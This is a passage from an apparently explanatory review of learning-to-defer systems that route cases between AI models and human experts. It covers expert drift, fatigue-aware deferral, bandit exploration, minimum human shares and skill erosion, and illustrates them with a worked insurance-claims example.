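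These results are compatible with the galaxy experiment because the two studies varied different things. Hemmer and colleagues used a version of Compare Confidence, which selects images that people are likely to get right, so the groups saw different images and the deferred ones were easier for people. In the galaxy experiment, all groups saw images from the same pools in different proportions. A deferral system can therefore raise people's overall accuracy by sending them cases they find easier, but also lower their accuracy on those same cases by sending too many of one type.

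Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to confidence, since people who worked on deferred images felt more capable. They estimate that confidence accounts for about half an image out of the 3.4 extra images per person that the informed group got right. Even that may be an overestimate, because people who find a set of images easy will feel more capable.

The results also show the reverse of the insurance example. The published averages imply that the model deferred about 17 percent of images and was right on about 79 percent of those it kept. A rule that compared this with people's 84.5 percent accuracy on the deferred images would send people more images. But the model was right on 75.8 percent of all images, while people who received a random selection were right on only 67.1 percent. Measured human accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how well people would do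 on all cases, depending on how the system chooses which ones to defer.

The way a system presents a deferred case can also change how accurate people are. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* tested this with 198 people and 80 of the Serengeti photographs that its model had deferred. People were right 61.9 percent of the time when told that the model had deferred an image, compared with 58.4 percent when told nothing about the model. The researchers suggest that being told about the deferral led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy overall. On images that the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent in the other conditions.

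### When the assignment of cases lowers true accuracy

In the insurance example, the reviewers' measured accuracy fell but their true accuracy did not. In the galaxy experiment both fell, and the two effects can be roughly separated. People in the balanced group scored 75 percent. They found smooth galaxies harder, so if 90 percent of their galaxies had been smooth and their accuracy on each type had stayed the same, they would have scored about 73 percent. The group that actually received this mix scored 65 percent, so the mix itself caused a real loss of accuracy of about 8 points. With 90 percent non-smooth galaxies, the expected score was about 77 percent and the actual score was 66, a loss of about 11 points.

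Deferral can therefore cause the human errors that are later used as evidence against people, even without an early run of bad luck. Comparing people and the model on the same cases can fail to reveal this. Suppose a model is right on 70 percent of both types of galaxy. People who see a balanced mix would beat it on both, with 72 and 78 percent. People who see mostly smooth galaxies would get only 62 percent of those right, and a comparison on the same images would correctly show that the model was better. Moving the smooth galaxies to the model would improve accuracy under the current mix, but giving people a more even mix might improve it further.

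If the system takes away both types of galaxy equally, the mix people see stays lopsided, and there is no obvious reason for their accuracy to recover. If it takes away only smooth galaxies, the mix becomes more even, and accuracy on the remaining smooth ones may improve, provided people still receive enough of them for the system to detect the improvement.

Pesenti and colleagues kept each person on one mix throughout, so their experiment can't show whether the loss is reversible. Results from Lyu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is. Twelve of their novices did a session with feedback in which abnormal cells became rare, then began a session without feedback in which half the cells were abnormal. They remained reluctant to call cells abnormal throughout the 120 images shown at that rate. An office that restores a balanced mix may therefore also need to tell its reviewers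 about the change or show them their results.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. Caruso and colleagues describe a method with better evidence, from earlier research on visual search. Researchers inserted short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback between long blocks in which targets were rare, and people remained more willing to report targets afterwards. An insurance office could do something similar with old claims whose outcomes it already knows.

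## Two systems that adjust deferral as the expert changes

People's accuracy also changes for reasons unrelated to the deferral system. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. A deferral rule that ignores the time of day would send these radiologists just as many scans in the late morning, when they are less accurate.

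The best rule for a changing expert is the one Mozannar and Sontag gave for a fixed expert, with the time t added:

defer if P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x).

The right-hand side is the model's chance of being right on a given case, which stays the same all day, while the left-hand side changes with the expert's accuracy. Adjusting the rule therefore helps only if the expert is sometimes more accurate than the model and sometimes less. If she is always better, or always worse, a fixed rule does just as well.

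### How the network uses the last result

Mou and colleagues call their system EDA-L2D, for Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer. Its main version uses a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each case to the next.

For each case, an ordinary network turns the image or text into a list of features. The recurrent network combines these with its hidden state and a number that is 1 if the expert's last observed answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The system then computes a score for each possible answer and one for deferring. If the deferral score is at least as high as all the others, the system sends the case to the expert. Otherwise it gives the answer with the highest score.

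The system can check the expert's answers only on the cases it defers. When it keeps a case, it gets no new result, so the network receives the last one, a 1 or a 0, again on each case until the next deferral. Before the first deferral, the network receives a fixed starting value.

The training data contain the expert's answer to every case, so during training the network always receives the expert's result on the previous case, and five zeros in a row mean five mistakes in a row. In use, five zeros can also mean one mistake followed by four cases that the model kept, and the network has no separate input to tell it which happened. In one test the starting value was 0, so until the first deferral the network received the same input as after a mistake.

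The hidden state also lets the network track its position in the sequence, so it can learn a schedule, for example that the expert usually tires after the thirtieth case. Mou and colleagues also built a simpler version that uses a separate deferral score for each position and no feedback.

### Tests with three kinds of drift

The researchers compared EDA-L2D with an ordinary learning-to-defer system that had no information about time. All the experts were simulated, because the available datasets don't contain an expert's answers to every training case.

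The first test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had each labelled 200 of the images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another's accuracy briefly fell to about 15 percent and then recovered. The third's declined in the second half and then partly recovered.

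| Expert's pattern | Ordinary deferral | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Short lapse and recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Decline and partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The gains came from deferring more images while the expert was accurate and fewer after the expert declined, so these shifts to the model were warranted. When the researchers replayed the three people's real answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance.

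The largest loss from withholding all feedback was 0.36 points, with a standard error of 0.21. As long as the expert follows the pattern seen in training, the position in the sequence predicts most of the change in accuracy, and the expert's results add little information.

The second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. The shape of the fatigue curve came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts needed more correction as the day went on. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the system scores a scan with a given condition higher than one without it. AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 with a curve based on the trainees in general, and from 0.774 to 0.806 with one based on the emergency department.

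To get these results, the researchers multiplied the drift within each day by six for the first curve and by three for the second, because the original drift was too small to alter any deferral decision. They call this a stress test. It shows that the method can follow large swings in accuracy, but a hospital whose radiologists vary less might gain nothing.

In the third test, the system had to sort 24,783 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive posts and neither. The expert's accuracy followed invented curves. EDA-L2D gained 1.35 points when the expert declined steadily, 1.33 when the expert warmed up and then tired, and 0.88 when the expert improved with practice.

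### An unnoticed recovery

Suppose the insurance office uses a much simpler version of EDA-L2D. The model is right on 88 percent of claims, and all claims are equally hard. The system has learned that a reviewer is usually right 90 percent of the time, and it subtracts 6 percentage points from that estimate whenever the stored result is "wrong". The stored result starts the day as "right". One morning, a headache reduces the reviewer's accuracy to 60 percent on claims 2 to 4.

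| Claim | Her true accuracy | System's estimate | Who decides | Her result | Stored result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | Reviewer | Right | Right |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | Reviewer | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3–4 | 60% | 84% | Model | None | Wrong |
| 5 onwards | 90% | 84% | Model | None | Wrong |

Claims 3 and 4 should go to the model. From claim 5 she is again better than the model, but the stored result can change only when she decides a claim, and she gets no claims while the stored result is "wrong". This is the hot stove effect within a single day. It can also happen without a headache, since a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten claims. A trained network would probably react less strongly to a single mistake, but it would then receive the same 0 on claim after claim, which in training meant a long run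 of mistakes.

The learned schedule can bring her back. If she is usually right 95 percent of the time after lunch, the afternoon estimate is 95 − 6 = 89 percent, which is enough for her to get a claim. One right answer then restores the stored result. In this simplified system, she returns as soon as

her usual accuracy at that time − 6 points ≥ the model's accuracy on the claim.

The schedule can't help if her usual accuracy stays at 90 percent all day or falls in the afternoon. It also can't help with an improvement missing from the training data, such as the effect of a course she took last month.

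She may also start receiving claims again when a difficult one comes up. If the model has only a 70 percent chance of being right on a claim, her estimated accuracy of 84 percent is high enough for the system to send it to her. But claims that are hard for the model are often hard for people, so her first result after the break is more likely than usual to be another "wrong". This could not happen in Mou and colleagues' simulations, where the expert was equally accurate on easy and hard cases.

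Restarting the network every morning would limit the damage to one day, provided the starting value is favourable enough for her to get a first claim. The published tests were limited in a similar way, because each sequence started afresh and the longest was 60 cases.

Two of those tests are relevant to recovery. In one, the researchers lowered the CIFAR-10 experts' accuracy by up to 15 points for five images. Feedback was more useful during these dips, adding as much as 0.58 points. Over the next five images, EDA-L2D's advantage over ordinary deferral was back to normal. The learned schedule could handle this recovery because the experts had returned to their familiar curves.

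The other test continued for ten images beyond the trained sequence, where the network had no learned schedule. If the expert with the short lapse was 10 points more accurate there than at the end of training, EDA-L2D did 0.5 points worse than ordinary deferral. This would be consistent with the system sending too few images to an expert who had improved. But for the expert with the partial recovery, EDA-L2D did 1.0 point better than ordinary deferral after an improvement and 1.6 points worse after a decline.

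Old results also seem less useful than inaccurate ones. For the expert with the sharp decline, passing on results only every ten images reduced the benefit of feedback from 0.36 points to 0.15, while reversing 30 percent of the results at random reduced it only to 0.27. These differences are small and imprecise, but they may matter when a system carries a result forward over many cases, because the result gets old.

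Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a recovery can go unnoticed, and they suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. Because of the risk to human oversight, they also recommend that experts can still override the system. In the insurance office, an override would protect only the claims that a reviewer sees.

### Estimates that change without new results

In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting system that can pay for the forecasts of other models. Instead of carrying the last result forward when feedback is missing, the system keeps an estimate for every expert that continues to change between consultations, following patterns from past data. It also updates each estimate using the actual outcomes and the forecasts of other experts that tend to move in the same way.

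Suppose the insurance office's 6-point reduction shrank by a tenth with each claim. After 11 claims it would be below 2 points, and the reviewer would get work again even though the system had no new data about her.

The researchers tested this idea by withdrawing three experts and later letting them return. On one set of weather data, the average cost was 2.906 when the system kept its changing estimates and 2.915 when it reset them, compared with 3.089 for the best competing method, so most of the advantage came from other parts of the system. The method also needs an archive of past forecasts from all the available experts, which few offices have for their reviewers. The system doesn't explore, so it could still miss a change in a reviewer that neither the archive nor the outcomes revealed.

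### Random choices among changing experts

Dang and colleagues designed a system that does explore. In each round it receives a case and a list of the available experts, then either gives one of the possible answers itself or passes the case to one expert. Afterwards it learns only whether the answer or expert it chose was right and, if it deferred, what the consultation cost.

The probability γ of picking at random among the available options shrinks over time. In round t, the main theorem sets it to

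γ = t^(−1/3), but never more than ½.

The system gives more weight to results from unlikely choices when it updates its scores. If an expert had a one-in-100 chance of getting a case, the result counts 100 times. This keeps the evidence about rarely used experts unbiased but makes it noisy. The cases assigned at random are also a fair sample of all cases, unlike those an expert gets through ordinary deferral.

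In the insurance office, the six options would be "pay", "refuse" and the four reviewers, so a reviewer who never has the highest score would get a sixth of the random claims. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 claims a week.

| Time in use | Claims assigned at random | Random claims per reviewer per week | Weeks for a reviewer to decide 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10% | 17 | 10 |
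| One year | 2.7% | 4.5 | 24 |
| Ten years | 1.2% | 2.1 | 49 |

In the earlier example of single checks, 100 claims were enough to separate good reviewers from weak ones fairly reliably. With this schedule, a reviewer who improves after ten years would need almost a year to show it. The shrinking rate makes sense if the experts' accuracy eventually settles. If people keep changing, this delay is a reason for a minimum rate that doesn't shrink, as in FALCON, the system in the next section.

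After a year, exploration with reviewers causes only about one extra mistake a month if it sends 4.5 claims a week to a reviewer who is 5 percentage points less accurate than the model. The random "pay" and "refuse" decisions would affect about nine claims a week and cause about three extra mistakes a week if the model is otherwise right 85 percent of the time. The office could leave these random decisions out, because it can score the model on any claim whose right answer becomes known.

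The cautious rule from Saketos and colleagues, which protects against overestimating the model, instead explores only where evidence is thin. If a system expects 100,000 queries, the model must get 133 reviewed answers in a row right at a given confidence level before the rule treats it as at least 90 percent accurate at that level. The rule counts old evidence as much as new because it assumes that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. An office that used a similar rule for its reviewers would need to let old results expire.

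### Experts who drift between perfect and random answers

Dang and colleagues tested their system on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts began by classifying two categories perfectly and guessing at random on the other two. Their expertise gradually shifted. The first expert, for example, went from knowing categories 1 and 2 to knowing categories 3 and 4. The experts' availability also changed at random.

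The system did follow the changes, since the experts it consulted remained highly accurate on the stories they received and its overall accuracy rose during the drift. About 6 percent of its choices were random overall, and the rate fell to 3 percent by the end. The paper doesn't compare the system with a version that never explores, so it's unclear how much the random choices contributed. The researchers also updated the scores with a different method from the one in their proofs.

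A smaller experiment used real people's labels for photographs degraded with random noise. The researchers added extra errors to the labels to give each group of people different strengths. The three groups were right on 43 to 45 percent of all images, but on 58 to 80 percent of those the system sent them. Overall accuracy was 65.2 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for a simpler rule that chose an expert at random whenever the model was unsure.

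### What the guarantee leaves out

Dang and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A fixed strategy can send different cases to different experts, but it uses the same scoring formula throughout. Regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per round approaches zero. It may do so slowly, since reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds.

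The proof assumes, roughly, that a single fixed strategy can be best in every round. For a changing expert, this means the data on each case must include whatever predicts the change. Suppose a reviewer is right 70 percent of the time in the first half of the year and 94 percent in the second, while the model is right 85 percent of the time all year. If the data don't include the date, the best fixed strategy is to leave every case to the model. A system that ignored the reviewer all year would have no regret by this measure, although deferring to her in the second half would have raised accuracy for the year to 89.5 percent.

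The guarantee also assumes that the system's choices don't affect the experts. Dang and colleagues allow accuracy to vary over time in any way, as long as every change is fixed before the system makes its random choices. The guarantee therefore covers an expert whose answers go from perfect to random, but not one who gets worse because the system stopped sending her cases. The other systems make similar assumptions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues compare querying an expert to forecasting the weather, which doesn't affect the weather. Mou and colleagues' simulated radiologist gets just as tired on a day with no scans as on a day with many.

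If the experts do react, low regret can be misleading. Suppose a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time when she gets regular work but only 80 percent when she gets very little, and the model is right 85 percent of the time. A system that sends her very little will measure her accuracy at 80 percent. Regret compares the system with always using her, but it is calculated as if her accuracy would still have been 80 percent, so the system appears right to prefer the model.

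*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proposes a different measure, called policy regret, which accounts for how the other side would have reacted to a different strategy. Here that means comparing the system with a reviewer who gets regular work and is right 90 percent of the time, so the system falls short by 5 points. The paper proves that, in general, no algorithm with this limited kind of feedback can guarantee that average policy regret approaches zero.

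Such a guarantee is possible if the reaction depends only on the recent past. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines this as a reaction to the last m strategies. The 2012 paper's method keeps the same choice for a batch of rounds, long enough for the reaction to settle, and learns from the batch's average result. If a reviewer's accuracy depends on how much work she had in the past month, the office would have to give her regular work for well over a month before judging her. If skill takes years to fade or return, the batches would have to last years.

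## A system with a minimum human share built in

The systems in the previous section do not account for how their own choices affect the expert. FALCON, introduced in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), does. It models how each case a person decides changes that person's accuracy on the next. Training also pushes FALCON to keep the share of cases people decide between a lower and an upper bound.

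FALCON handles images in sessions of 100 or 200. For each image, it receives the image itself and a count of how many the person has already decided in that session. The count rises by one when the person gets an image and stays the same when the model keeps it. The person's accuracy improves during a short warm-up, reaches a peak and then declines. After the peak it follows

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n₀))),

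where n is the count, n₀ is the count at which accuracy is halfway between the peak and the base, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's examples, the peak is 100 percent, the base is 70 percent and k is 0.1. In a 200-image session, this person peaks after 10 images and is right about 98 percent of the time after 50, 85 percent after 75 and 72 percent after 100.

FALCON learns by reinforcement over many simulated sessions, earning a reward for each correct final answer, whether the person or the AI gave it. Deferring an easy image early on therefore lowers the expected reward later, because the person is more tired when a hard image arrives. The fatigue curve differs from session to session, and the system's only information about fatigue is the count.

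Mou and colleagues contrast this approach with their own, which uses the expert's observed results. FALCON's rule stays fixed once training ends, so it is not adaptive deferral in the sense used here. A few unlucky mistakes can't lead the system to send a reviewer fewer cases, but the system also can't detect if she tires much faster than the simulated people did.

### How the two bounds work

The upper bound limits overwork. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number. The lower bound is the minimum human share. In simplified form, training maximises

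accuracy − λᵤ × max(0, h − upper bound) − λₗ × max(0, lower bound − h),

where h is the average human share over the simulated sessions. The multipliers λᵤ and λₗ set the size of the penalties for too much and too little human work. They change as training proceeds:

new λᵤ = max(0, λᵤ + α(h − upper bound))

new λₗ = max(0, λₗ + α(lower bound − h)).

For a human share of about 0.6, the researchers set the bounds at 0.55 and 0.65. Suppose both multipliers start at 0.001, the step size α is 0.035, and the system defers 70 percent of images. The share is 0.05 above the upper bound, so λᵤ rises to 0.00275, while λₗ falls to zero. If the system then overcorrects and defers only 50 percent, λₗ rises to 0.00175 and λᵤ falls to zero. FALCON's actual steps go in the same direction but differ in size because it uses a more elaborate update method.

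A multiplier grows for as long as the human share stays out of bounds, so even a small shortfall eventually brings a large penalty. This pushes the system to defer enough images to people to meet the minimum, even if the model is better on all of them. When the share is within the bounds, neither penalty applies and the system optimizes only for accuracy.

### Tests with simulated people

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. They measured accuracy at every human share from 0 to 100 percent and calculated the area under the curve, which is roughly the average accuracy across all shares.

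| Images | Classes | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 100 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 4 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Photographs labelled by emotion | 8 | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Microscope images of collagen fibres | 3 | 84.6 | 86.1 |

On the first set, they also tested the system with three kinds of expert, without retraining it. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 2.5 points when the expert stayed accurate, 4.6 with normal fatigue and 4.2 with rapid fatigue. When the expert stayed accurate, dividing the work was no better than giving it all to one side. Much of the benefit of sharing the work in these tests therefore seems to come from sparing people fatigue.

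All the human decisions on deferred images were simulated. For what the paper calls a real-world study, the researchers took a published curve showing radiologists' recall falling from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammogram readings and applied it to the colon images. As in Mou and colleagues' simulations, the simulated people are equally accurate on easy and hard images at a given level of fatigue.

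### What the lower bound leaves open

The bound applies to an average during training. Once FALCON is in use, the multipliers no longer play a role, and the trained network alone determines where each image is sent. The published procedure does not check the human share during a session. If the images in daily use were easier for the model than the training images, the share could fall below 55 percent. An operator who needs a firm minimum would have to add a separate rule.

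FALCON also chooses which cases fill the human share. Picking those where a person adds most helps accuracy, but it gives a poor sample for measuring how well people perform overall. In the insurance office, if the minimum were filled with hard claims, the reviewers' record would stay at 75 percent however long the minimum was in place.

At the start of each session, the count returns to zero and the person is rested. Zhang and colleagues intend this to approximate a night's sleep. Long-run skill loss can't occur in the model, because someone who has decided no images for a year starts as accurate as someone who worked the day before. Apart from missing the warm-up, a person in the model who gets less work is only less tired.

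### Guaranteed shares in bandit algorithms

Researchers on multi-armed bandits have studied firmer minimums, mostly as a form of fairness. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, require that after every round t, each option i has had at least

⌊rᵢ × t⌋

tries, where rᵢ is its guaranteed fraction and the brackets mean rounding down. Their algorithm first checks whether any option has fallen behind its guarantee by more than a set tolerance. If so, it picks the option that is furthest behind. Otherwise, any ordinary bandit algorithm can make the choice. Because the rule applies after every round, an office with a 10 percent guarantee couldn't ignore its reviewers until December and then send them a year's worth of claims.

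If the human option really is worse, guaranteeing it a share of the work causes extra mistakes for as long as the guarantee lasts. Suppose the reviewers are right 5 percentage points less often than the model and are guaranteed 10 percent of 1,000 weekly claims. They make five more mistakes a week than the model would on the same claims, or about 260 a year. That rate never falls, so the total loss, usually measured as regret, grows in proportion to the number of claims.

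Patil and colleagues instead compare their algorithm with the best policy that also keeps the guarantee. This measure doesn't count the 260 mistakes, and the remaining regret stays below a constant after enough rounds. For this office, their proof requires about 414,000 claims, or eight years' work, before that bound applies. Until then, the algorithm may still need to send claims to the reviewers more often than the guarantee requires in order to learn that they are worse.

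*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes two algorithms designed to give each person a minimum share of turns. The first reserves fixed turns. With two people and a 25 percent minimum, the first turn in every four goes to one person and the third to the other, while a standard algorithm assigns the second and fourth by performance. The reserved turns are left out of the regret calculation. The second algorithm assigns some turns at random, so that each person has at least a 25 percent chance of getting every turn, but this meets the minimum only on average.

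### A test with Tetris players

Claure and colleagues tested the fixed-turn version on pairs of people playing Tetris together online, and analysed data from 282 players. Each game had 30 turns of seven pieces, and the algorithm chose who played each turn. The minimum share per player was 25, 33 or 50 percent.

Weaker players trusted the system more when the minimum share was 33 percent than when it was 25 percent. Their trust was also higher at 50 percent than at 25 percent, but not statistically significantly so. Team scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The median score was highest at 50 percent, even though equal turns gave the stronger player less to do.

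One reason may be that weaker players scored less per turn when the minimum was low. The researchers suggest that people who got few turns made less effort. Another reason could be the negative bias that Nie and colleagues proved, which can't arise when turns are equal.

Every group in the experiment had a minimum. In pilot games, the algorithm divided the turns about the same way with no minimum as with a 25 percent minimum, because scores varied a lot and the algorithm kept exploring. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of introducing a minimum, and even less about the effect of one as low as 2 percent.

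### Minimums for noticing change

When people's accuracy changes, a minimum share can also help a bandit algorithm detect that a neglected option has improved. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that reserves a constant share γ of rounds for trying every option equally often. The algorithm compares each option's latest results with the ones just before. If they differ by more than a set amount, it discards all its records and starts learning again.

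In the upper limit they prove for the regret, the term for the reserved rounds is proportional to γ and the term for noticing changes late is proportional to 1/γ, so a larger share increases the first and reduces the second. The best share grows with the square root of how often changes occur. An office whose reviewers' accuracy shifts four times a year would need twice the share of an office where it shifts once.

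The formal guarantee is too demanding for most offices. To cover 5-point changes over a year of 52,000 claims, Cao and colleagues' formula requires comparing about 108,000 results per option. The formula allows for any pattern of results between 0 and 1 and makes false alarms extremely rare. The algorithm can work with much less data, and in tests on Yahoo data its regret was at most half that of the best existing method.

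In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) generalised the method to many combinations of bandit algorithm and change detector. They keep the results of the reserved rounds out of the records the bandit algorithm uses for its ordinary choices. An insurance office could likewise keep a separate record of the claims it assigns at random, since only those are a fair sample.

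A constant share also causes extra mistakes in quiet periods. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) proposes reducing the share while no change appears and restoring it after the algorithm detects one. The gap between checks grows roughly with the square root of the time since the last restart. This reduces mistakes while nothing changes but, as with Dang and colleagues' shrinking rate, the system takes longer to detect a reviewer's improvement after a long quiet period.

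### How large a minimum the office needs

Suppose the office sends its reviewers a random sample of its 1,000 weekly claims and eventually learns the right answer to each. If they are right 90 percent of the time, the standard error of their record after n claims is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.3 / √n.

For 90 percent to be two standard errors away from 85, n must be (2 × 0.3 / 0.05)², or 144 claims.

A sample of 144 claims is enough to make a false alarm unlikely, but it would miss many real declines. If the reviewers' true accuracy had fallen to 85 percent, a test that raised the alarm at 85 percent or below would detect the decline only about half the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes how to calculate the sample size for such a test. The office needs about 316 claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline and a 2.5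 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Minimum human share | Human decisions per week | Weeks to reach 144 | Weeks to reach 316 | Accuracy lost if people are 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 50 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 0.25 points |
| 10% | 100 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.5 points |

The 2 percent minimum causes one extra mistake a week if the reviewers are 5 percentage points less accurate than the model. If they are 5 points more accurate and could be deciding 200 claims a week, leaving those claims to the model causes ten extra mistakes a week. A year of the minimum therefore causes about as many extra mistakes as five weeks of leaving those 200 claims to the model when the reviewers are better.

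A minimum also gives reviewers who failed the ten-claim check a chance to return to ordinary work. If four reviewers share the 20 weekly claims equally, each gets 50 more in ten weeks. By then, 84 percent of the dropped reviewers whose true accuracy is 90 percent would have a record of at least 85 percent, compared with 13 percent of those whose true accuracy is 80 percent. The office would still have to act on the new records to return anyone to ordinary work.

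Random selection is slower at finding an advantage on one type of claim. In the earlier example with 200 hard claims a week, reviewers were right on 75 percent of them and the model on 65 percent. The office needs 75 hard claims to separate the two figures by two standard errors. A random 20 claims a week would include about four hard ones, so this would take 19 weeks. If the office instead drew ten claims at random from the hard ones and ten from the easy ones, it would have enough in seven and a half weeks. It would then have to weight the two groups by their real proportions when calculating overall accuracy.

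### One hundred claims and fifty reviewers

The 144 claims are enough to judge the reviewers as a group, or one reviewer who decides them all. If the office has 50 reviewers and a 10 percent minimum, each gets two claims a week. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time gets both right in 81 percent of weeks, and one who is right 85 percent of the time does so in 72 percent. Each reviewer would need 72 weeks to reach 144 claims, or almost seven years with a 2 percent minimum.

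Hospitals have had the same difficulty. The National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013, according to *Individual surgeon mortality rates*. Critics questioned whether surgeons performed some operations often enough for the figures to show which of them had too many deaths. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* reports a study of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals over 30 months. The median reliability of their individual results was 0.1, on a scale from 0, where the differences between records are entirely due to chance, to 1, where they are entirely real.

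Suppose half of the 50 reviewers in the insurance office are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent. If each reviews two claims a week, the reliability of their individual records is about 0.04 after one week and reaches 0.5 only after 25 weeks, or 50 claims each. Until then, the office could use the pooled record to decide how much work people should get as a group, but it would have little basis for choosing between individual reviewers.

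### Measurement, practice and staffing

A minimum human share can serve to maintain people's skills as well as to measure accuracy. To maintain skills, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that a system should perhaps occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise assign elsewhere. The concern is that people who no longer do the work can't judge the results. The proposal gives no figure for how much work people would need to do to keep their skills.

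A practice minimum has to apply to each person, as it does in rules for regulated work in medicine, aviation and nuclear power. If a reviewer needed 25 claims a week to stay competent, four reviewers would need 100, or 10 percent of the office's claims. Fifty reviewers would need 1,250, more than the office receives. The claims should be varied, and reviewers should decide them without seeing the model's answer. The claims needn't be a random sample, and some could be old ones whose outcomes the office already knows.

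Practice can prevent more mistakes than it causes, even if people remain less accurate than the model. If reviewers decide 10 percent of the 1,000 weekly claims and are 5 percentage points less accurate than the model, they cause about 260 extra mistakes a year. Suppose practice keeps them 10 points more accurate than they would be without it, and they have to decide all 1,000 claims a week whenever the model breaks down. Practice then prevents 100 mistakes in each week of breakdown, which outweighs the extra mistakes if the model is down for more than about two and a half weeks a year. Any model errors that skilled reviewers catch at other times would add to the benefit.

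A minimum may also help keep staff available. Patil and colleagues mention guaranteeing online workers a fraction of the tasks to give them a reason to take part. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) analyse a firm whose AI system outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Involving a worker more lowers output now but builds skill for later. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to gain and the firm needs them as a reserve.

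If workers can change employers and firms can't compete on pay, the result can reverse. Jobs that build skill then help a firm attract workers, especially the more skilled ones, whose extra skill is worth most to other employers. The firm may therefore give them the most hands-on work. But if workers care little about which job teaches them more, the firm invests less in everyone because they might leave. Singh and colleagues derive these results from a two-period mathematical model, without data on actual firms.

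The table shows how the requirements differ for the office with four reviewers.

| Purpose | What the minimum has to fix | Suitable cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Number of decisions by a certain date | Random, or random within each type | 20 claims a week to judge the group in seven weeks, or 80 to judge each reviewer |
| Practice | Hands-on cases per person | Varied, and decided without the model | 25 claims per reviewer a week, 100 in total |
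| Availability | Number of trained staff and their hours | Work that gives them a reason to stay | Four reviewers on the staff, so that they can take back 200 claims a week |

A random claim that a reviewer decides without seeing the model's answer provides both a measurement and some practice. Random claims are mostly easy, though, so a reviewer who also needs practice on hard claims would have to get those separately. The office should leave these added hard claims out of the random sample's record.

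A flat percentage, such as the 25 percent human share in Texas exam scoring, does not directly set any of these quantities. If the office grew to 100,000 claims a week, a 2 percent minimum would produce 2,000 human decisions a week, enough to judge the group within a day. If it shrank to 100 claims, the minimum would produce only two, and reaching 144 decisions would take well over a year.

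## A model in which delegating work erodes the skill to do it

The practice minimum of 25 claims a week in the last example was an assumption. A real figure would depend on how much a reviewer learns from the claims she decides and how much she forgets when the model decides instead. Huang and Vishnoi model both effects with a pair of equations in which a person delegates more work whenever the AI does better than she does. They wrote the equations for a learner who chooses how much to rely on AI, but these also fit a deferral system whose software makes the same comparison.

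### Learning, forgetting and delegating

A reviewer's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Her expected loss on a task is (1 − s)², so s is not the share of claims she gets right. The delegation level, p, is the fraction of her tasks that goes to the AI. The AI's skill, a, is on the same scale and stays fixed. Decay strength, D, is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. When her skill is 0.5, a delegated task lowers it D times as much as a task she does herself raises it.

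Skill changes at the rate

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps].

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which is faster when the person does more of the work and has more left to learn. The second represents forgetting, which is faster when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. FALCON assumes the opposite, that work tires people and rest restores them. The factor s(1 − s) slows changes in skill near 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it to keep skill between those limits, and they do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

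Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

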